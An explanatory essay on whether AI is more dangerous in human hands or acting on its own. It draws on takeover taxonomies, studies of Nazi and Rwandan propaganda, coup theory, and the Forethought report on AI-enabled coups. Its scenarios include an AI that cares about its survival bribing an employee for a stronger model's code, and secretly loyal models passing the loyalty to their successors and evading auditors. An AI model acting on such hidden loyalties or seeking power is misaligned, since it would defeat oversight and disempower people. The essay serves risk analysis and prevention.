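# Persuasive leaders and robot armies: is AI more dangerous in human hands or acting on its own?

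## What is being compared

Researchers who study the gravest risks from artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two ways most people could lose their say over how their societies run. In an *AI-enabled human takeover*, a person or small group uses AI to gain power over a country or the world that others can no longer check. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain such power themselves, for goals their developers and users did not intend. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models, reprinted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), describes both. The company would consider a global takeover by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's to be among the most catastrophic outcomes, along with an illegitimate seizure of power by any group of humans using AI, including Anthropic's own employees.

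People disagree about which deserves more worry. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of speakers' arguments about AI risk, found eight speakers who argued that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any danger to civilisation must start with the humans who direct them. Seven speakers argued that powerful AI would end up in a few hands and give its owners an unprecedented capacity to monitor and control whole populations. These are counts of arguments, not poll results. The speakers partly share a concern about human actors, but they differ over whether human misuse is a risk instead of autonomous systems or in addition to them.

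### Two questions in one slogan

The claim that a persuasive leader is more dangerous than a robot army is a quick way to argue that AI is more dangerous in human hands, but it combines two separate questions. One is whether somebody wins power by persuasion or by force, and the other is whether a human or an AI sets the goal. Most people picture the persuasive leader as a human and the robot army as a machine uprising, which leaves out AIs that persuade and humans who command robot armies.

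| | A human sets the goal | An AI sets the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A demagogue wins a country over with AI-written propaganda | An AI talks officials into yielding control to it |
| Force | A president sends obedient drones against the legislature | An AI commands drones against the people trying to stop it |

People take all four of these cases seriously. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers the human column. It describes an automated military coup, in which someone who controls enough military AI systems turns them on the state. It also describes an actor with such a large lead in AI labour that it can use superhuman strategy and persuasion to convince others to cede power, which the profile calls "even more sci-fi". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is a prominent advocate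 for the AI column. His public lecture series, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), covers the advantages that AIs would have against humanity in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

Tom Davidson, lead author of a report on AI-enabled coups from the research group Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that a tiny group of people might seize a country by using AI for new weapons, control of military systems, persuasion, political strategy and cyber operations. An AI acting on its own could use almost the same capabilities, so listing them doesn't show whether AI is more dangerous in human hands or on its own. A system persuasive enough to win a nation over for a demagogue could also influence officials for its own ends, if it had any.

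The rows also overlap. Dean Ball's essay *These Parchment Barriers* launched a blog at OpenAI but gives only his own views. He points out that the state's monopoly on force has always consisted of soldiers, police and officials whose support the ruler needed, funded by taxpayers who had to be willing to pay. He quotes David Hume's remark that political leaders have "nothing to support them but [popular] opinion". On this account, anyone who has taken power by force had already persuaded the people holding the weapons. Ball worries that autonomous systems may soon let states project force without cooperative soldiers or police. If he is right, the president with obedient drones is a new kind of case, and "persuasive leader or robot army" is a poor way to frame the choice, because a robot army would let an unpersuasive leader rule.

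One serious scenario does not fit in the table. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they depended on human participation, and that this dependence ends once machines are more competitive than people in almost every role. In their account, companies and governments each respond to competitive pressure, and people end up with no influence over either, even if nobody coordinates a grab for power.

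### Misuse, misalignment and the seat of intention

*Misuse* means that an AI system carries out its user's harmful intentions. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. An AI-enabled human takeover is misuse at the largest scale, and an AI takeover is misalignment at that scale.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make the same distinction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a future AI far better than humans at every kind of intellectual work. They call a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI could cause what they call an AGI takeover catastrophe. Power and resources help with almost any final goal, so a system with the wrong goal and enough ability has a reason to take control from humans. An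 aligned AGI could cause an AGI misuse catastrophe, because it will pursue whatever its controllers want, and they may want it to manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders.

A would-be dictator therefore needs an AI that is aligned at least well enough to obey him, because he cannot carry out a plan with a badly misaligned one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung first call this a dilemma, then weaken the claim. They think that both catastrophes can be avoided with luck, and that how far reducing one risk raises the other is a question for empirical work on particular techniques.

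The narrow definition matters because researchers use "misaligned" in several senses. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies one, "Takeover Avoidance", in which a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". By that wording, an AI that faithfully carries out a tyrant's orders is also misaligned, so the definition doesn't separate human misuse of AI from AI acting on its own.

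Even the narrow sense is ambiguous, since developers and users can want different things. Suppose an insider at an AI company gives a military system a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve him. The system is misaligned from the point of view of the army that bought it, but it works as the insider intended. This case counts as a danger of AI in human hands, because a human chose the goal.

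*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) also sorts scenarios by who holds the intention. It develops an approach from *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a broader taxonomy based on whose actions lead to a risk, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. The 2025 paper covers only omnicide, meaning events that kill all or almost all humans. It classes an event as unintentional if nobody intended to kill, and otherwise by whether the intention lay with a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI. A scenario that fits several of these five categories goes into the earliest one in the order listed here.

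Critch and Tsimerman's sorting is counterintuitive because it counts a robot army that has slipped out of everyone's control as a case of human intention. In their story about states, rival countries hand control of their borders to fleets of tens of millions of drones and hard-code the "red lines" that trigger an attack. One violation sets off an automated response, which crosses a deeper line on the other side, and the machines keep fighting while the populations behind them die out. No leader wanted that outcome, but Critch and Tsimerman still file it under states because the leaders meant to kill some people. They borrow from criminal law the idea that such an intent carries over to the unplanned victims.

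In the story about AI, the takeover depends on bribery and human followers for much of its length. A social media system that has begun to care about its own survival sends a robot with a bag of cash to an impressionable employee of an AGI company. Partly bribed and partly frightened, the employee hands over the source code of a more capable system. When the two AIs announce that they control the internet, a sizeable minority of humans accept them as the new government, and a war between humans follows.

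The scheme has two drawbacks for this comparison. It leaves out any takeover that most people survive, which is presumably what a dictator who wants subjects to rule would prefer. It also counts every mixed case as human-caused, because the AI category comes last. For example, if a government starts a war of extermination and an AI with murderous aims of its own finishes it, the scheme classifies the case under states. A tally of scenarios meant to show whether humans or AIs are the greater danger would therefore depend partly on the order of the categories.

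### Power and its extreme concentration

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that a person dealing with others can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), adapt this into an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call AI-driven power concentration extreme when AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire enough power, of any kind, to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

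A scenario has to satisfy all three parts of the definition. *Acquisition* can be gradual, as when one laboratory slowly extends its lead, or instantaneous, as when someone hacks the systems or builds specific loyalties into them. Unequal access to hardware is another route. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent by value in the first quarter of 2026, and say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Those figures show concentrated access to an important input, but not the power to override everybody else.

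*Disempowerment* is what the actor then does to others, and Stead and Hobbs divide it into political, economic, military and epistemic forms (epistemic here means controlling what people know and believe). The military and epistemic forms correspond roughly to the force and persuasion rows of the table. Economic disempowerment fits neither row well. If a government cannot run without a company's AI services, the company can dictate terms without using persuasion or force. An actor can also gain power at nobody's expense. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models respond to requests that would shift power, distinguishes this from removing someone else's power without gaining any, and from gaining power by taking it.

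*Entrenchment* happens when a distribution of power becomes very hard to reverse. Loyal AI systems might replace the generals and senior officials who could otherwise depose a ruler, and values built into those systems might outlast the ruler's death. Arguments about concentration often don't explain how power would become entrenched. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentration alone establishes neither catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. 80,000 Hours concedes that seizing even the most powerful government would not put a group in charge of every important decision, since no institution holds that position today. A successful takeover of a country can therefore fall well short of extreme power concentration.

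Weber's definition doesn't require the actor to be human. Christiano's description of an AI takeover matches it closely. AI systems with their own goals are in control, as humans are now, and anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The two dangers are therefore comparable in principle, because in both a human or AI actor gets its way and everyone else is unable to resist.

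### What "more dangerous" can mean

Someone who calls one danger greater than another may mean that it is more likely, that it would be worse if it happened, or that an extra hour of work on preventing it would do more good. Stead and Hobbs propose to assess risks by likelihood and severity, and the usual way to combine those is

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity}.$$

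The three senses can give different answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. On a severity scale from 0 to 100, danger A has a probability of 10 per cent and a severity of 40, so its expected harm is 4. Danger B has a probability of 4 per cent and a severity of 90, so its expected harm is 3.6. A is more likely and has the higher expected harm, but B is worse if it happens. If an hour of work lowers the probability of either danger by the same tiny amount, it does more than twice as much good on B, because B's severity is 90 and A's is 40. But if so many people already work on B that another hour achieves only a third as much there, the hour does more good on A.

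This is why 80,000 Hours rates problems by how neglected and solvable they are, as well as by their scale. It ranks power-seeking AI takeover first, but it also places AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, partly because it knows of only a few dozen people working on that problem.

The two dangers also share causes, so an hour spent on one can move both. Write $\Delta p_H$ and $\Delta p_A$ for the amounts by which the hour lowers the probability of a human and of an AI takeover, and $S_H$ and $S_A$ for their severities. The value of the hour is then

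$$\Delta p_H \, S_H + \Delta p_A \, S_A.$$

Audits that look for hidden objectives in a model should make both terms positive, since they can detect tampering by humans and by AIs. Other work may make one term negative. For example, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse because they make a system more useful to whoever controls it.

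No single kind of evidence is enough to estimate all of these quantities. History includes many human seizures of power but no AI takeover. Theory can show how a mechanism would work but not how often, and ethical argument helps in judging severity. Experiments measure how well current models persuade, obey or defy people under controlled conditions. Deployed systems show what happens outside the laboratory, though so far on a scale well below the takeover of a country. Experiments also cover the two dangers unevenly, and Martorell and colleagues note that work on people who use AI to seek power remains largely theoretical.

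Forecasters have estimated the probability of both dangers, but Christiano says any figure for AI takeover is subjective opinion because there is neither a quantitative model nor a reference class to draw on. The estimates also rest on different assumptions. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) estimates the chance that a very small group ends up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Christiano's most alarming estimate assumes that developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Nonplus's assumption that AI systems do what their controllers intend rules out most of what Christiano fears, so comparing the two numbers can't settle which danger is more likely.

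## What history shows about leaders, persuasion and armed force

People have seized countries many times, and social scientists have measured some of what helped them. Their work bears mainly on whether people win power by persuasion or by force. Adolf Hitler is the usual example of a man who became a dictator through persuasion. His party's share of the vote rose from less than 3 per cent in 1928 to more than 37 per cent in July 1932, and he spent much of the time in between giving speeches.

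### Hitler's speeches and the Nazi vote

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether Hitler's speeches won votes. They traced 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking in public, and the March 1933 election. They estimated that total attendance was at least 4.5 million, and looked at election results in about 1,000 German counties.

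Simply comparing the places Hitler visited with the places he didn't would be misleading, because he chose his stops. He favoured populous areas and, once he began to travel by plane in 1932, places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely he was to visit each county, paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to get a visit, and compared how the vote changed in the two:

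$$\text{effect} = (V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $V$ is the Nazi share of eligible voters in the visited county and $C$ is the share in its unvisited match. If the share rose by 15 points in both, the estimated effect of the visit is zero. A county counted as visited if its main town lay within ten kilometres of a speech. Selb and Munzert excluded counties 10 to 20 kilometres away from the comparison group, in case people there had travelled to hear Hitler.

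Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically distinguishable from it. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, the estimated effect of a visit was negative. The largest effect was a fall in turnout of 2.4 percentage points in visited areas in 1930. The lower turnout seems to have hurt the Communists without helping the Nazis, which fits other historians' evidence that Nazis used violence around their events to frighten opponents.

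The one clear exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, cut the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler chartered a plane and spoke 21 times. Hitler's visits raised his vote by roughly one percentage point in the places where he spoke, but he lost the election by about 16 points.

This method can't detect anything that raised the Nazi vote everywhere at once, such as Hitler's national reputation as a speaker. Selb and Munzert doubt that his speeches had much reach beyond the places where he gave them, since the public media were mostly hostile to him and few people read the party's national newspaper. They also accept that the speeches may have raised money, recruited members or made the party look energetic. The finding is therefore that a visit from Hitler, on top of everything else the party was doing, changed few votes,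 which is a narrower claim than that his oratory didn't matter. Selb and Munzert think accounts of demagogues' powers leave out mass unemployment, voters' detachment from the established parties and weak institutions.

Mass support made Hitler worth bargaining with, but his appointment as chancellor depended on a few men who misjudged him. Hindenburg refused to appoint him after the July 1932 election, and the Nazi share of the vote fell to 33 per cent in November. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, then negotiated with Hindenburg over an arrangement that was supposed to constrain the Nazis, and Hindenburg appointed Hitler on 30 January 1933.

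### Who controls the channel

Once in office, Hitler could use the radio. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2013), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used two abrupt changes in German radio content to test whether the Nazi vote changed differently where reception was good. They calculated signal strength in each of 958 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between.

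| Period | What the radio carried | Estimated effect on the Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1929 | Culture and entertainment, with almost no politics | None in the 1928 election |
| 1929 to January 1933 | Political news that favoured the government, with the Nazis almost entirely off the air | 4.1 points lower in September 1930 |
| From 30 January 1933 | Nazi propaganda | 2.9 points higher in March 1933 |

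Hitler had never spoken on the radio before he became chancellor. In the five weeks before the March 1933 election he did so 16 times, and the government kept most of its rivals off the air. He had presumably not become more eloquent since taking office, but he now controlled the stations.

Adena and colleagues also estimated a persuasion rate, the fraction of the audience that changed its behaviour because of what it heard. Assuming four voters per radio subscription, the rate was 36.8 per cent for the government's message against extremist parties in 1930 and 9.8 per cent for the Nazis' message in 1933. The gap doesn't show that democrats were better propagandists, because the Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mostly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio, and because it is easier to put voters off a party than to win them over. The 1933 vote also took place amid terror, after the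 government had suspended most civil liberties and arrested the Communist leaders, so the radio estimate covers only part of what Hitler gained from holding office.

Propaganda could also backfire. After 1933, Nazi radio broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews and antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper in towns with a long history of antisemitism. Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts reduced both in towns that had historically not been antisemitic. They take this as evidence that the radio changed some people's minds, because broadcasts that only signalled that the state would tolerate attacks should not have reduced denunciations or letters anywhere.

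Rwanda's genocide of 1994 is a harsher case. That April, after unknown attackers shot down the president's plane, extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government and began a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), in effect became the new government's broadcaster. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the killing the station caused. Rwanda is so hilly that a village's reception depended largely on which hills happened to stand in the way. He compared reception in each village with the number of people prosecutors later charged with genocidal violence there. In total, they charged about 77,000 people as members or accomplices of organised groups such as militias and 432,000 as individuals.

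He found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a village's radio coverage raised participation by 12 to 13 per cent. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, roughly 10 per cent of the total, to the station. He estimated that broadcasts added 6,000 militia members in places that could hear them and another 16,000 through contact with neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the effect spread because the station persuaded some local leaders, who then recruited others in person.

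RTLM's broadcasts mattered because of who stood behind them. Besides spreading hatred, they informed listeners that the authorities would not protect Tutsis or punish anyone who killed them or took their property. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2012), an earlier version of the study, included a model in which mass media can increase violence by helping people coordinate, apart from any effect of the content. Someone willing to join a mob but afraid to act alone learns from a popular broadcast that his neighbours have heard the same call.

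The political scientist Scott Straus was sceptical of giving the radio too large a role. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a Good Authority blog post about an early version of the estimate, gives his main argument as being that radio messages "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence". The post calls this plausible and notes that the estimate could not disprove it. The two claims are compatible, since the station may have added a tenth to a genocide that was already under way and still have had no such effect in a peaceful country. Reception also differs from listening, because a village within range of the transmitter may have had few working radios.

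Evidence from the two countries suggests that a leader's eloquence matters less than his control of a channel of communication and of the state. Control of a channel lets him reach people who would never come to a rally and silence anyone who might answer him. Control of the state changes what his words mean to listeners. If an opposition politician calls for violence, they have to wonder whether the police will arrest them for taking part, but if the head of government calls for it, they can assume the police will not. Selb and Munzert similarly argue that Nazi propaganda took full effect only after the party had begun to control the state, social organisations and the mass media.

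### How much one person matters

If control of the state matters this much, an individual leader should make more difference where fewer institutions can block him. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tested this with economic growth. Countries often change leaders because of how the economy is doing, so a change in growth under a new leader is weak evidence that the leader caused it. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy. They left out assassinations because a failing economy can provoke them.

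They modelled a country's growth in a given year as

$$g_{it} = \nu_i + \theta\, l_{it} + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $\nu_i$ is what is normal for country $i$, $l_{it}$ is the quality of its leader, $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the random variation from year to year, and $\theta$ measures how much leaders matter. If $\theta$ is zero, average growth in the years after a death should differ from growth in the years before it only by as much as random variation would produce. Jones and Olken found that the changes were larger than that. By their estimate, a leader one standard deviation better than another adds 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which is a lot for a national economy.

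Growth changed when autocrats died, especially those who had ruled without parties or legislatures to contest their decisions, but Jones and Olken found no such change when democratic leaders died. This is the best quantitative evidence that one person can matter a great deal under autocracy, and it suggests that the lack of constraints makes the difference. Democracies presumably have gifted and terrible leaders too, but courts, parliaments and elections limit how much either kind can affect the country.

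Growth is an imperfect stand-in for danger, though. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in civil or foreign wars after leaders died, but wars are so rare that a sample of 57 deaths might not reveal a change. Even autocrats without formal constraints also face some limits. *Leader Value Added*, a later paper on leaders and growth, points out that rulers who face no competitive elections still usually rely on the support of various groups, who have to judge whether the ruler is good for them.

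### Why rulers have needed other people

Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse an order, leak it or change sides. Political scientists have studied this *need for cooperation* in several ways.

Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *The Logic of Political Survival*, built a general theory of politics around it. In their terms, the selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the supporters he can't do without. A leader survives by giving the coalition more than a challenger could credibly promise it. In a democracy the coalition is so large that the only affordable reward is good policy for everybody. A dictator with a small coalition can pay its members. He can also frighten them, because anyone who helps a challenger to power risks being left out of the next coalition. If a coalition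 of 1,000 comes from a selectorate of one million, the average member has about one chance in a thousand of a place in the next one, so he stays loyal. Both groups are hard to measure in real countries, but the theory explains how a ruler hated by millions can be safe as long as he keeps a few thousand people content.

Those few thousand also watch one another. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, explains military coups. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Few soldiers want to fight other soldiers from their own country, so most want to be on whichever side will win.

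Suppose, to simplify, that every soldier will join a coup if he expects more than half the army to join. The coup will then succeed if everyone expects it to succeed and fail if everyone expects it to fail, even though the soldiers may have exactly the same opinion of the government in both cases. Plotters therefore need to make the army expect success, which helps explain much of what they do. They seize a radio station and announce a victory, without exaggerating it so much that nobody believes them. They occupy well-known buildings. Sometimes they gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone present has already agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects, since each commander who stays silent makes the claim more believable to the rest.

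A minority can win this way. Davidson gives the example of a plotter who has a tenth of the army behind him, while most of the other soldiers prefer the incumbent. If those soldiers can't safely find out what their colleagues think, each may go along with a coup that most of them dislike. Persuasion and force are hard to separate in such a case, because the plotter needs some armed men, but mainly to convince each of the other soldiers that the rest will go along.

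Winning over the army is not always enough to govern. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that was so unpopular that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic regime. The soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else, and the country could not function without the people who had stopped cooperating. Military coups are now very rare in robust democracies, but Davidson thinks these countries are less secure against an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can check him. His clearest example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020. Such a leader has to keep giving his supporters justifications they can rally behind, so persuasive skill helps him at every step.

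Refusal can also bring a government down. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 whose aims included overthrowing a government or expelling an occupier. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of this difference to the number of people who took part. A peaceful movement can attract people of all ages and backgrounds, so soldiers are more likely to have friends or relatives in the crowd. Campaigns succeeded more often when members of the security forces defected, though some may have defected because the campaign was already succeeding, since soldiers have good reason to abandon a losing government.

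### A refusal in Moscow, August 1991

The attempted coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991 shows in detail how refusal works. On 18 August, two days before President Mikhail Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty loosening Moscow's control over the Soviet republics, senior officials visited him at his holiday house in Crimea. Gorbachev found his telephones dead just before they came in. They demanded that he declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers, and when he refused, they kept him there.

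The plotters formed a committee of eight that included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. Officially, they commanded nearly every armed person in the country. Early on 19 August, state radio and television announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the committee was in charge. Television showed *Swan Lake*, and columns of tanks drove into Moscow.

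The plotters had seized the channel and moved the troops, as Singh's account implies they should, but they left a rival free. Boris Yeltsin had been elected president of Russia, the largest of the republics, two months earlier. Men from Alpha, an elite KGB unit, were waiting near his country house that morning, but no order to arrest him came. He drove to the Russian parliament building, and around midday he climbed onto one of the tanks outside and read out a statement that the committee's takeover was illegal. That evening the crews of several tanks went over to his side.

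The committee then undermined its own claim to have won. Its nominal leader, Vice-President Gennady Yanayev, appeared at a televised press conference with trembling hands. The main evening news, which the committee supposedly controlled, included footage of Yeltsin on the tank. Viewers across the country, including soldiers, could now see that the outcome was still undecided.

By 20 August tens of thousands of people had surrounded the parliament building, and commanders were planning to storm it that night. Alpha would lead the assault, supported by paratroopers and interior ministry troops. Officers who inspected the site reported that an attack would kill a great many civilians. Members of Alpha told their commander they would not take part. The head of the paratroops, Pavel Grachev, was in contact with Yeltsin's side and held his men back, while the head of the air force urged the defence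 minister to withdraw. Three young men died that night when protesters confronted a column of armoured vehicles in an underpass near the building, but the assault did not take place. On the morning of 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city. Gorbachev was back in Moscow by the next day, and the authorities arrested the plotters.

The officers who hesitated had good reason to claim later that they had acted on principle. Some probably did refuse on moral grounds, and others were probably waiting to see who would win. Either way, each unit that held back gave the next one a reason to do the same. Yeltsin's speech helped, partly because it reached soldiers who could act on it and partly because he had been elected. The episode also qualifies the lesson from German and Rwandan radio. The plotters controlled state television but still failed, because they could not use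 it to make their victory look believable.

However, refusal is an unreliable safeguard. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Chinese leadership removed him and found commanders who would obey, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. People can stop a ruler who needs their cooperation, but only if enough of them refuse at the same time and the ruler can't replace them quickly.

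### The argument from precedent

Some people think history is enough to show that AI is more dangerous in human hands than acting on its own. Yanagizawa-Drott cites the political scientist Barbara Harff's count of as many as 22 million noncombatant deaths since 1945 in nearly fifty genocides and political mass killings, most of which ruling elites sponsored or started. No AI takeover has ever happened. On this view, anyone who worries more about AI acting on its own than about human leaders puts a speculative danger ahead of a proven one.

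The human half of the argument is sound. People who control governments have repeatedly used them for mass murder, and nobody needs a theory of machine motives to believe that it could happen again. The other half is much weaker. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that AI systems able to take over a country would try to do so, and let $E$ be the observation that none has taken one over. Bayes' rule gives the odds on $D$ after making the observation:

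$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

The observation counts against $D$ only if it was less likely with $D$ true than with $D$ false. But no AI system has yet had the means to take over a country, so there would have been no takeovers whether or not $D$ is true. Both probabilities in the middle fraction are therefore close to 1, and the odds hardly change. Similarly, the fact that no atomic bomb had killed anyone by July 1945 was no evidence of how deadly the bombs were. The absence of AI takeovers will become real evidence only if systems capable of a takeover exist for some time without carrying one out. This is not a reason to think that $D$ is true, but the case for or against it has to rest on something other than precedent.

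History is a limited guide even to what humans would do with AI. The studies of rallies and radio involved one message broadcast to everybody, so they can't show what a system could do by tailoring its arguments to each listener. Researchers have to test that directly. More importantly, every leader in the historical record held power through people, and a future ruler might not have to if machines could replace soldiers and officials.

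It isn't obvious how forces that could not refuse orders would change this record. Rulers' need for cooperation has stopped them only from doing what too many of their helpers would refuse to do, and many people have been willing to help with atrocities. In Rwanda, prosecutors charged about half a million people with taking part in the genocide. A ruler whose forces could not refuse could have ordered the assault in Moscow and expected it to happen, so past atrocities may understate the danger. On the other hand, elites have often carried out mass killings against groups they saw as threats to their power, and a ruler whom nobody could threaten would have less of that motive. He would also have less reason to care whether his subjects lived well or even survived, since he would no longer need their work or loyalty.

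## How AI could free a leader from needing followers

In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a ruler could acquire forces that never refuse orders. They consider future AI systems that outperform human experts at AI research and at most of what seizing power requires. They argue that even established democracies would not be safe from a very small group with such systems.

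Large projects have always needed many willing people. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of projects that size have to convince their staff that the work is good, or at least tolerable. AI workers would remove this need, and anyone with enough computing power could make more of them by copying. The argument depends on further progress in AI, though. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

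### Where obedient machines would come from

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that would make a coup easier: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

*Singular loyalty* means that developers openly build AI systems to obey one leader over the law and any institution. A head of state could bring this about in stages. His government starts replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems, perhaps because a rival country is doing the same. Someone then has to decide whose orders the systems follow when orders conflict, and he insists on his own. By then, AI may have replaced many of the officials who would have objected, and the new systems may have no way to report wrongdoing. If he later cancels an election, he no longer depends on the work of anyone who could resist.

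Armies already expect obedience, so a designer who automates the chain of command could leave out a human soldier's ability to refuse an unlawful order. This could happen even if the leader isn't planning a coup at the start.

*Secret loyalty* would suit someone who could never get such systems approved openly, such as the head of an AI company. He tells the company's AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty to the next. If AI does most of the company's research, he needs few or no human accomplices. The company sells the models to the government and the armed forces, where they behave as the buyers expect until he gives the signal. Hadshar adds that the leader might never need to seize a radio station, since the systems could quietly ignore some orders and carry out others. Auditors can search for secret loyalties, but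 they might struggle to find any hidden by a developer with much better AI than theirs.

*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else has. A company might keep its best model for internal use, or a secret government project might restrict its model to a handful of officials. The people with access could put the equivalent of a huge expert staff to work on weapons, cyber attacks, strategy or persuasion, without having to corrupt anybody else's systems. For example, 80,000 Hours imagines an AI-run campaign that lobbies each member of the US Congress separately and intensively, including with offers of money and superhuman help with re-election. A leader with this advantage would still need some followers but could win them over much more easily.

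### From obedient machines to a coup

The simplest way to seize power without followers is through the armed forces. A head of state could turn military AI systems on the legislature if they were loyal only to him or her, and a company's chief executive could do the same if the systems were secretly loyal to him or her. A group far enough ahead in hacking could take over military systems that other people had built with proper safeguards, or disable them while a small force took control.

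Other routes to power don't depend on the army. A group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to design new weapons and run the factories that make them, until the group had a force of its own. An elected leader could take the slower path of an executive coup, using AI to plan his strategy, watch his opponents and do the work of civil servants who resign in protest.

A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. As Hadshar notes, a few soldiers have sometimes been enough to take a country once everyone else believed they had won, and a modest number of drones could be enough too.

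Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that armed forces adopt new technology slowly because existing suppliers resist replacement, procurement takes years and officers distrust what they don't understand. Hadshar agreed that this is often true, but said it made her more worried. The Manhattan Project took only four or five years under wartime pressure, and she fears that armies will delay for a long time and then rush, with little experience of checking AI systems properly. Even an army that took its time might fail to check them properly. If one company's AI were far ahead of all others, it might be the only AI capable of checking the company's products, and the army would have no reason to trust the result.

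Every route to a coup requires AI to become capable enough, institutions to hand it weapons or vital work, safeguards to fail, and somebody to want to try. To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers set rules against their systems helping with a coup, audit those systems for secret loyalties, and share advanced capabilities among several parties. They also recommend that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. If the rules worked, AI systems could refuse to take part in a coup, as human participants can.

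### An illustrative coup with ten units

A small model shows when machines would help a plotter and when they would get in his way. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. Suppose an army has ten units, a coup needs at least eight of them, and each human unit complies with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If $X$ is the number of units that comply, the coup succeeds with probability

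$$P(X \geq 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{10-k} \approx 0.38.$$

Now replace five of the units with machines that always obey. The plotter needs only three of the five remaining human units:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.84.$$

His chances have more than doubled, although half the army is still human and no more willing to help him than before.

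But the machines might not obey. Suppose all five machine units run on one AI system, which obeys the plotter with probability $r$. If the system refuses, he has at most five units and the coup fails, so his chance of success is $0.84r$. When $r$ is below about 0.46, this is lower than the 0.38 he would have with an all-human army. A robot army can therefore be a better safeguard against a coup than a human one, if its designers have made it likely enough to refuse an unlawful order.

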